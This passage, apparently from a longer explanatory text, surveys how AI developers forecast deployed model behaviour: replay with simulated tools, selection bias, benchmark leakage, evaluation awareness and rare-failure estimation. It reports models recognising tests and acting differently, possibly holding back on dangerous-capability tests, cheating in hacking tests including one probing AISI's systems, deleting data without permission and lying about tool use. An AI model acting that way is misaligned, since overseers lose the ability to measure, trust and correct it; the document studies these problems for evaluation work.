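A developer can't run the full decomposition before release, because it needs real conversations with the new model. The developer can still check the environment by replaying the old model on that model's past conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5, with a median error of 1.2× for harmful content and 1.5× for misaligned conduct. OpenAI then forecast the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 by comparing simulations of the two models, rather than a simulation with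 real use. Errors that affect both models equally then cancel out. This is plausible for harassment, where the simulated rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were both too low (37.6 and 36.5 per 100,000, against real rates of 56.0 and 63.4). The comparison will still mislead if the simulation suppresses a behaviour in only one of the models.

Changes to the simulation can also prevent anyone from checking an old forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts for that model and warned that some had significant biases. By the time GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it considered it impractical to compare the forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. A developer could avoid this by keeping a copy of the old graders and software until it has checked the forecast.

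### Old public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave more in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

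In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real ones. They report that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but too imprecise to enforce a contractual limit on how often either occurs. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the real rate, even though the conversations predate the behaviour.

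The forecasts were much worse for six categories tied to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll describe the errors there as about 37 times as large as in the other categories. They must have measured this differently from their other averages, because these six are among the eight misalignment categories they tracked, and the average error over all eight was only 3.6×. The 37 is therefore better evidence that these categories are harder to forecast than of how much harder they are. The difficulty seems clearly due to how short the sampled conversations are. About two thirds contain no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

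Outsiders also can't usually see a model's reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when they look for misaligned conduct. Without the reasoning, the average error for these categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1× in Williams and colleagues' analysis, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts of concealed uncertainty lost the most accuracy, probably because a grader that sees only a confident answer has trouble telling that the model was unsure.

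### Agreement with a synthetic audit

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies by sending them 10,000 WildChat prompts and using GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order (a rank correlation of 0.973).

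The two methods may agree because faults in everyday conversations reveal a general tendency that also leads to serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll offer a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall score also largely reflects everyday faults, such as making things up or agreeing too readily to requests. They don't know which is right. If the cautious explanation is right, the agreement is little evidence of whether either method can predict rare, serious misbehaviour.

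Both methods gave similar trends over time, so release dates may also explain part of the agreement, as with the benchmarks that Zhu studied. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative, as would comparing WildChat results with Petri's scores for serious misbehaviour alone. The judge might also favour models from its own company. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the models' order, but that doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share. WildChat and Petri are also both surrogates. The evidence that WildChat results are informative about real use comes from the comparison with ChatGPT's traffic, which covers only OpenAI's models.

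### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs or contact other services, and the results depend on the state of those systems at the time. Developers often can't restore that state. They also can't safely let an untested model act on live systems, because it could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

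Williams and colleagues used a second language model to play the tools. When the agent issues a command, this *tool simulator* writes the result that the agent would probably have received. The researchers tested it on about 120,000 runs of coding agents by OpenAI's own staff, and gave it four aids:

- The record of the original run, so that the same command can get the same result, including a temporary failure.
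- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that don't need outside systems.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other runs.
- Read-only access to network services.

A GPT-5.4 judge tested realism by comparing two continuations of the same run, one real and one simulated, and trying to pick the real one. If the judge can't tell the difference, it should pick the simulated one half the time. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all of them.

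That result shows that one judge, with instructions tuned over eight rounds, couldn't find a difference, but another judge might. For its later models, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6, acting as the judge, picked the simulated run as real 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The lower figures could mean a better judge or a less convincing simulation. Simulated search users that fooled a detector were hardly better at ranking search systems, and a tool simulator could also look realistic but cause too much or too little misbehaviour.

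Comparing how often misbehaviour occurs in simulated and real runs is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past work with simulated tools, the rates in most categories were close to the real ones, and OpenAI describes them as "just about" within the margins of error. OpenAI also checked one forecast from the simulation, which was that GPT-5.6 would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When its staff used the model, OpenAI saw increases similar in size to those predicted, though it doesn't publish the figures in the text of its report.

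For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6's. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in real use could still be smaller or larger, partly because Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original ones.

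Most of these tests replay only the final turn of a task, although for an agent one turn can include many actions. The original record also becomes less useful once the new model acts differently from the original, because the simulator then has to invent more of the results of its actions. In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI writes that a test should match the length of real runs as well as their mix.

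### When the new model changes what users do

In the formula for contract performance, the mix of tickets $P$ doesn't depend on the assistant. In a running system it often does. If $P_\pi$ is the mix that arises when assistant $\pi$ is in use, the target for a new assistant is

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{new}}}\big[g(\text{new}, x)\big], \qquad \text{while replay estimates} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{old}}}\big[g(\text{new}, x)\big].$$

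Suppose the old assistant's mistakes led to 40 complaints for every 100 opening messages. The new assistant gets 5% of opening messages and 20% of complaints wrong. On the old conversations, it makes 5 + 8 = 13 mistakes in 140 replies, an error rate of 9.3%. In live use, it receives only 10 complaints because it handles opening messages better. It then makes 5 + 2 = 7 mistakes in 110 replies, or 6.4%, so replay overstates its error rate.

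The estimate can also be wrong in the other direction. Once customers learn that the new assistant can issue refunds, they may bring it disputes that they used to settle by phone. If 50 such disputes arrive for every 100 opening messages and the assistant gets a fifth of them wrong, the error rate becomes 17 in 160, or 10.6%. The assistant's success rate on each kind of message doesn't change, so reweighting by the new mix of messages would give the right error rate in both cases, but the company can't measure that mix until the assistant is in use.

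An experiment with AI agents shows how accuracy on recorded inputs can fail to predict behaviour when each action changes later inputs. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on a circle. At each step, every agent read a description of the others' relative positions and chose to move forward, move back or stay, which changed what the others would read next. Describing the same positions with a few summary numbers instead of either of two kinds of histogram changed the behaviour of the whole group. Agents based on GPT-5.4 mini gathered in one place in all 12 runs with the summary numbers in which their moves could bring them together, but never did so with the histograms.

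Running so many language models is expensive, so Ezaki and colleagues trained a small statistical model for each kind of description to predict what an agent would do. All three models were accurate enough on held-out inputs that the researchers had designed. But the training data for the two histogram models didn't adequately cover the situations that arose when agents interacted, and the researchers stopped before testing those models in a running group. The third model had predicted that agents would stay put in some situations where they moved. After the researchers revised it, its average predictions for 44 new group runs improved, though not for every outcome. They point out that replaying a fixed sequence of situations can't test feedback, because the agents' choices don't affect what comes next.

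The experiment used seventeen agents on a circle, a setup very different from a support channel, so it doesn't show how large such errors are with real customers. For ChatGPT, the 2.5× limit on errors from changed conversations suggests that feedback was modest between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were successive models in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results provide little evidence about a model that gains a major new ability, which is when users are most likely to change what they ask for.

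The support company can measure some of the feedback by assigning a small random share of customers to the new assistant. If it then replays the new assistant on conversations from both groups, any difference beyond chance comes from how the conversations developed. A trial of a few days would capture the drop in complaints but would probably miss the extra disputes, since customers need time to learn what the assistant can do.

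## When the surrogate is used for selection or recognised as a test

A test that used to predict live results can stop doing so because of how people use it, even if customers keep asking for the same things. If the company keeps whichever assistant scores highest, it will tend to pick one whose score overstates how well it performs with customers. Developers who know a test may also train for it. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it does with customers.

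### The best of many candidates

Suppose the company tries many prompts, and every one of them gives an assistant that truly resolves 84% of tickets. The engineers test each assistant on its own random sample of live tickets. Some samples happen to be easier than others, so the highest score is usually above 84%:

| Assistants tested | Average best score, 1,000 tickets each | Average best score, 200 tickets each |
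|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | 86% | 88% |
| 100 | 87% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 92% |

The highest-scoring of the 100 assistants would appear to meet the contract's 85% requirement, although none of them does. An assistant's score is right on average if the assistant is picked in advance, but picking one after seeing the scores introduces bias.

Real candidates also differ in quality. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of their true live rates, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the errors in their test scores, and $e_N$ the average highest value among $N$ draws from a standard bell curve (1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100). If both the rates and the errors follow bell curves, the winner's score overstates its live rate by an average of

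$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}\; e_N.$$

When $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are both two points, the best of 10 candidates scores 2.2 points too high and the best of 100 scores 3.5 points too high. Selection still helps, because in this example the winner is truly better than the average candidate by the same amount.

More tickets reduce only the part of $\sigma$ that comes from sampling. If the grader favours long replies, the wordiest assistants gain on every ticket, and a search through 100 prompts will tend to pick one of them. When sampling is the only source of error and the test is large, selection inflates the winner's score only slightly. The best of 1,000 equally good image classifiers, each right 80% of the time, would score about 1.3 points too high on 10,000 images. This fits Recht and colleagues' finding that years of tuning models on ImageNet had caused little overfitting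 to its test set.

### Checking the winners

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies selection with a different kind of surrogate, a small statistical model that predicts how well a candidate design would perform, so that researchers don't have to build and test it. The paper uses three machine learning search problems with known true results for every candidate. Two involve choosing settings for a training method, and the third choosing among 15,625 neural network designs.

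They first measured how often each surrogate overrated a random candidate by more than a set tolerance. They then used the surrogate to select the top-rated candidate from a pool and measured how often it had overrated that candidate. On one problem, two linear surrogates built with the same method overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. With pools of 1,000, the first never overrated its top candidate by more than the tolerance, and the second always did. On another problem, ten such surrogates overrated between 28% and 33% of random candidates, but the rate for their top candidates ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%.

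Whether a surrogate selects well depends on which candidates it overrates. Mistakes about mediocre candidates do no harm if those candidates still rank below the best ones, but a single badly overrated candidate can be selected over all the others. If a surrogate overrates 1% of candidates, and each of those outscores all the rest, the top scorer in a random pool of 100 will be overrated 63% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). Ma and Zhao also prove that a surrogate can have an $R^2$ arbitrarily close to 1 and still rank the worst candidate first.

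The researchers propose checking the candidates the surrogate picks instead of a random sample. They draw a pool of candidates, let the surrogate pick one, measure its true result, and repeat. If none of 300 picks fails, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. This result applies only to that surrogate and that source of candidates, so a retrained surrogate must be checked again. Across 432 surrogates, the results of a similar check with 120 rounds had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with how far the surrogate's picks fell short of the best available. For $R^2$, the correlation was as low as 0.33 on the network designs. These problems are very different from customer support, so the figures may not carry over, but the argument for checking the surrogate's picks doesn't depend on them.

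The support company has only one winner to check. Scoring it on 1,000 new tickets removes the effect of luck in the first sample, and the 87% in the table would fall to about 84%. The same grader would still score long replies too highly, so experts also have to mark some of the winner's own live conversations. A correction learned from all 100 assistants would be too small if the winner gained most from the grader's bias. If the company rejects the winner and tries the next-best assistants in turn on the same new tickets, it will soon be selecting on those tickets too.

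### Training on the test

A developer can also unintentionally fit a model to a test during training. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public code projects that are commonly used as training material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem description for some tasks. All three had therefore seen at least some of the test.

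Knowing the answer is most useful where the description leaves something out. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Just over a third of the 138 had tests that required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the description never mentions. Nearly a fifth had tests for features that nobody had asked for. The best published score had reached 80.9%, and a model that didn't already know the answers might struggle to score much above 84%, because the flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark.

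GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that isn't in the task description but appears in the project's later release notes. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, but leaks could have inflated the score by less or more than that, because the model may have solved some of these tasks by guessing well, and leaks may also have helped with ordinary tasks. Still, a rise of a few points near the top of the scale could easily reflect better recall of the test rather than better programming.

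OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review followed by further checks found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Some tests were too strict and others too lax. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones, and it's unclear what those passes measure.

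### Developers who know what the test covers

Even when the test items are secret, a developer may know what kinds of task a test contains and improve a model only on those. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, treat this as a game between an evaluator, who wants a model that is good at everything people need, and a developer, who wants a high score. In their theory, the developer makes real improvements rather than memorising answers, but these improvements may not be the ones people need.

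Suppose half of live tickets are simple and half are billing disputes, and the company publishes a test with only simple tickets. A vendor has time either to raise success on simple tickets by 4 points or to raise success on disputes by 20. Working on disputes would raise the live success rate by 10 points, compared with 2 for simple tickets, but it would not raise the test score, so the vendor will work on simple tickets. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome when it leaves out something that matters.

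Now suppose the company keeps its test private and scores one kind of ticket at random, and the vendor thinks there is a 40% chance that it will be disputes. Working on disputes would then gain the vendor 8 points on average ($0.4 \times 20$), against 2.4 for working on simple tickets. The vendor switches to disputes even if the company has no dispute tickets to test with, because the decision depends on what the vendor believes about the test.

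The belief won't last if the company repeats the test and disputes never come up. Once the vendor puts the chance below one in six, simple tickets pay better again. If an evaluator reveals $k$ tasks in each of $t$ rounds, out of $F$ possible tasks, Truong and colleagues show that the loss from a developer's learning is at most

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt + F},$$

where $B$ is the largest difference in score that two models could have on any task. This result assumes that the developer starts with correct beliefs about which tasks matter. With 400 possible tasks and 8 revealed per round, the limit exceeds $B$ after 17 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. Revealing fewer tasks slows the learning but makes each score noisier.

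The evaluator can restore the incentive by adding the kinds of task the test lacks, for example after complaints from users. In simulations based on a multiple-choice benchmark, the loss rose and then fell when the evaluator made such corrections, and kept rising otherwise. The theory explains why a published test that rarely changes is a poor incentive, but it gives little indication of how large the effect is in practice, because developers' beliefs are hard to observe. Outsiders also can't check private tests, a drawback that the theory mostly leaves out.

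### When a model could recognise a test

A test can also change the behaviour that it is meant to measure. Let $a$ be the share of test conversations in which a model recognises a test, and $a'$ the share of live conversations that it mistakes for one. Let $b_1$ be its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test and $b_0$ its rate otherwise. If the conversations are alike in other respects, the rate in the test differs from the live rate by

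$$(a - a')(b_1 - b_0).$$

Suppose an assistant makes an unauthorised refund in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real and 0.5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of test conversations and mistakes 5% of live ones for tests, the rate will be 0.8% in testing and about 1.9% in live use. The gap disappears if the model doesn't recognise the test while working, or if recognising it doesn't change its behaviour. Evidence that a model *could* recognise a test is therefore not enough to show that the test result is misleading.

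The evidence for that first step is strong. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests were both public and private, covered ability and conduct, and included exam questions and programming tasks. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misjudged came from people trying out the model or doing homework.

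When GPT-5.2 answered messages replayed from past conversations, the share classed as evaluations was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real traffic, so at most about 14%. Replay therefore removes most of the clues that an ordinary chat is a test, though it worked less well for GPT-6 Astra's coding tasks with simulated tools.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tried to separate clues in a test's surroundings from clues in the task itself. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and ran everyday tasks from the institute's own work in it. They asked Anthropic's models which of two transcripts came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the task gave a model an opportunity to sabotage safety research,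 the models could still identify the test, often because the situation was so sensitive.

A more realistic environment can't remove that second kind of clue. Souly and colleagues point out that the clue may not matter when real users bring the same kinds of task, because the model would then be just as likely to take real use for a test, making $a'$ as high as $a$ in the formula. This is a good defence of a test built from common requests, but a weak defence of one built around a dangerous situation that the model has rarely met outside tests.

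Open models are worse at this. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had 37 of them classify transcripts, and 24 did better than chance. The best model had a 71% chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, compared with 82% for people. When exam-like and casual wording each appeared in both tests and real conversations, the best figure fell to 62%, and some models that had done well dropped to chance because they had mostly been recognising a format.

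### Whether a model notices while it works

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested while it does the task. Evaluators usually search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. In Williams and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. These remarks show that the model sometimes notices a test, but not how often, because it may notice one without mentioning it.

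*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A developer who looked only at unprompted mentions might conclude that the newer model was less aware of tests.

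Researchers have therefore looked in models' internal activity for signs that they recognise a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in six open models that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which answers did (correlations below 0.19). The real and test prompts also differed in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues reduced the effect of these differences by deriving the signal from matched pairs of prompts, but the signal may still partly reflect what tests look like rather than awareness of being tested.

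For a harder check, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried several methods of reading the model's internal activity to predict which answers would contain the symbol, and none worked reliably. The symbol is an imperfect label because it depends heavily on exam-like wording, but the failure is still a reason not to treat the lack of a clear internal signal as proof that a model hasn't recognised a test.

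### Whether noticing changes behaviour

To show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter what the model believes while keeping the request the same. Nayan and colleagues did this by adding a sentence to 200 harmful requests. Across 35 open models, average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the sentence warned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Both sentences may have made the request seem more serious, so the experiment is weak evidence that the models complied less because they thought they were being tested.

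Other researchers have changed models' internal activity instead of the prompt. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) strengthened or weakened activity linked to test awareness in reasoning models and found that their safety behaviour changed in ways that varied between models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a November 2025 talk, describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This is better evidence of a causal effect, and it concerns a leading model of its time, but it isn't conclusive because a model that is less alert to suspicious content might also misbehave more for reasons unrelated to tests.

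Some evidence points the other way. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting remarks about being tested into open models' reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on the models' answers. The remark itself may matter less than the internal state behind it, or the effect may be small in those models.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, an open model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of following instructions could therefore look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use.

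Because these effects vary so much, an evaluator can't correct a safety score by a standard amount. The uncertainty matters most when the result is reassuring. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, which is evidence against a general tendency to sabotage. But a model that sabotaged only when confident it wouldn't be caught could also have passed, and the Anthropic models could distinguish these scenarios from ordinary use.

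### Tests of ability

Recognising a test should matter less when a model performs as well as it can either way. If a model can't solve an equation, recognising it as an exam question won't help. In the formula, $b_1$ and $b_0$, now read as success rates, are then nearly equal, so how often the model recognises the test makes little difference. This is fortunate because tests of ability are often the easiest to recognise. Before Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, more than a third of its answers on three of four general benchmarks mentioned that it was facing a test question.

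The argument is sound for many exam questions, but it assumes equal effort in the test and in use. Suppose an assistant checks every order twice when a ticket looks like a test, but only once when the customer seems real. Its 88% accurately measures its ability but overestimates how well it will handle live tickets, which is all that matters for a contract covering them. A model might also have a reason to hold back on a test of dangerous abilities if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions.

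Strong effort can also distort a score. AISI reports that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat in tests of hacking ability. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model tried to get into the institute's own testing systems from outside. An evaluator who counts a successful cheat as a solved task will overestimate the model's skill, so someone has to read the record of the run to check whether the model cheated.

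## Estimating rare failures

The support company's limit was one disclosure of another customer's data per 10,000 tickets. A run of 1,000 tickets without a disclosure was too short to check this limit, so the engineers need to know how long a run would be enough.

If the assistant discloses data in a share $p$ of tickets, and the tickets are independent, the chance of seeing no disclosure in $n$ tickets is $(1-p)^n$. The engineers look for the highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

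$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system has no failures in $n$ independent cases, its true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With no failures in 1,000 tickets, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the company's ceiling of 1 in 10,000. The company would need about 30,000 tickets without a failure to support its claim.

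An assistant that meets the contract can easily fail this test. One that discloses data at half the permitted rate has a 22% chance ($e^{-1.5}$) of handling 30,000 tickets without a disclosure. If a single disclosure occurs, the limit rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the company would have needed about 47,000 tickets.

The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the grader catches only half of the disclosures, 30,000 tickets with none flagged are still consistent with a rate as high as 2 in 10,000. Running 1,000 old tickets thirty times each also doesn't give 30,000 independent cases, because a dangerous kind of request that is missing from the 1,000 will be missing from all thirty runs.

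The problem is worse for large products. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 9.5% chance of appearing in a test of a million ($1 - e^{-0.1}$), yet a company with a billion conversations a year should expect about a hundred such failures annually. OpenAI can forecast fairly common faults by replaying conversations. Williams and colleagues registered a hypothesis that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear, but it covered only kinds that affect at least about 0.003% of ChatGPT's traffic. A fault just below that threshold could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

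### Sampling where failures are likely

If the engineers know which tickets are dangerous, they can test more of those and then weight the results to match the proportions in live traffic. Suppose 1% of tickets involve a shared account, and the assistant discloses data in one in 1,000 of these and in one in a million of the rest. The overall rate is then about 11 per million. A uniform sample of 10,000 tickets would contain about 0.1 disclosures on average, so it would probably contain none. A sample of 10,000 shared-account tickets would contain about ten.

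Suppose the engineers test 10,000 tickets of each kind and get the expected result:

| | Shared accounts | All other tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Share of live tickets | 1% | 99% |
| Tickets tested | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Disclosures found | 10 | 0 |
| Estimated contribution to the live rate, per million | 10 | 0 |
| 95% upper limit on that contribution, per million | 17 | 297 |

The estimate of 10 per million is close to the truth. But the other tickets make up nearly all of the traffic, and although 10,000 of them produced no disclosures, their rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Adding the two upper limits gives about 314 per million, more than three times what the contract allows. To get the total below 100 per million, the engineers would need about 36,000 of these tickets with no disclosures, slightly more than the 30,000 that a plain random sample requires.

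Oversampling is therefore much better for measuring a known danger than for ruling out an unknown one. It can show that the assistant discloses data too often, or whether a new version handles shared accounts better. To put an upper limit on the disclosure rate, the company may do better to change the system. If the software gives the assistant no access to other customers' records in ordinary conversations, and the access control works, the engineers can rule out most disclosures in those conversations without testing tens of thousands of tickets.

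Researchers also use this idea for a single request, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. They alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample replies from the altered version, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the original model discloses data once in a million replies to a certain message and the altered model does so once in a hundred. Among 1,000 replies from the altered model, about ten will be disclosures. If each has a weight of 1/10,000, the estimate is $10/1000 \times 1/10{,}000$, or one in a million. The original model would have needed about ten million replies to produce ten disclosures.

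*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes such estimates by steering a model towards harmful replies. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the search can also reveal how a model arrives at a failure, which helps developers prevent it. The weights are easier to get than those for tickets, because developers can calculate the probability of a given reply under both models. But the sample can miss a failure that the original model sometimes produces and the altered one almost never does. Provoking many severe failures may also be dangerous, even during a test, for example if an agent has access to real systems.

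### Extrapolating from the worst cases

The company might instead measure how close the assistant comes to failing on each test ticket. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method, developed at Anthropic. For each test message, the method estimates the *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A message with a probability of one in 10,000 will probably look harmless if the model answers it once, but it is more worrying than a message with a probability of one in a billion.

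The method then has three steps:

1. Convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which is higher for more dangerous messages.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between them and the logarithm of the share of messages that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, to forecast the worst message among $n$.

In an invented example with 1,000 test tickets, one ticket in 100 has a disclosure probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and the worst of the 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves as the number of tickets grows from 100 to 1,000. The forecast extends this trend as a straight line on the scale of $\psi$, which halves the exponent again with each tenfold increase in tickets. The worst of 10,000 tickets should therefore have a probability of $10^{-2}$, and the worst of 100,000 should cause a disclosure one time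 in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on messages that a language model had written to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 messages to forecast how likely the most effective message in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 was to obtain those instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 messages were used to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, which is more dangerous than being too high.

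The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

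In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) state the two assumptions the forecast relies on. The scores have to keep following the line far beyond the test set, and the test set has to include the kinds of message that will cause the worst failures in use. Suppose one ticket in 100,000 contains a hidden instruction that makes the assistant reveal data half the time. A test set of 1,000 will almost certainly have none of these tickets, so the engineers will fit their line to ordinary tickets and see no sign of the attack in the ten highest scores.

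Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on real messages, which were WildChat prompts that had been marked as toxic. The unwanted behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of another 2,050 prompts.

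That is a poor result for a forecast covering only about eight times as many prompts. Real users' messages probably vary more than messages a language model writes from one set of instructions, which would make the second assumption less plausible. The test covers one narrow behaviour in fairly small models, so it doesn't show how often the forecast fails for other behaviours or models. Still, it gives companies reason not to expect that errors will mostly overestimate the risk, as they did in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

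Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. But a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by putting the offensive word later in the reply, so they recommend checking the model with measurements that weren't used in training.

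Neither experiment tested what happens when users start asking different things. Jones and colleagues drew their test messages and simulated deployment from the same source, and they warn that attackers may adapt to a model. Their simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test, a much smaller increase than going from a few thousand test cases to billions of real ones.

### How many miles a low death rate requires

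Self-driving cars have faced this problem for longer than chatbots. Human drivers in the United States cause few deaths per mile, so even a dangerous car can drive a long way without killing anyone. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by RAND, a research organisation, based on a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three again:

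$$\frac{3}{1.09 / 100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers can take much longer. If they caused a fifth fewer deaths, a company would need to drive them more than ten billion miles to have a good chance of proving it. The RAND study *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence before release, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades or even centuries to drive the required miles.

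### Takeovers, near misses and reported crashes

Companies and regulators therefore look at events that happen more often than deaths. During testing, a human safety driver can take over from the software, and California has required companies to report these takeovers, which it calls disengagements. They are a surrogate for the crashes the car might have had without a human. But a nervous driver takes over earlier than a relaxed one, and a company that tests on difficult streets will have more takeovers than one that tests on empty roads. Lin and colleagues, whose "evaluation contract" appeared at the start, note that California didn't design these reports for comparing companies. The reports also left out driving in other states, on private roads and in simulation.

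Evaluators of driving systems can use near misses, such as hard braking or passing very close to a cyclist, as a proxy for collisions. This assumes that the ratio of near misses to collisions is the same for every driver. But a computer that reacts faster than a person might brake hard more often and still collide less often.

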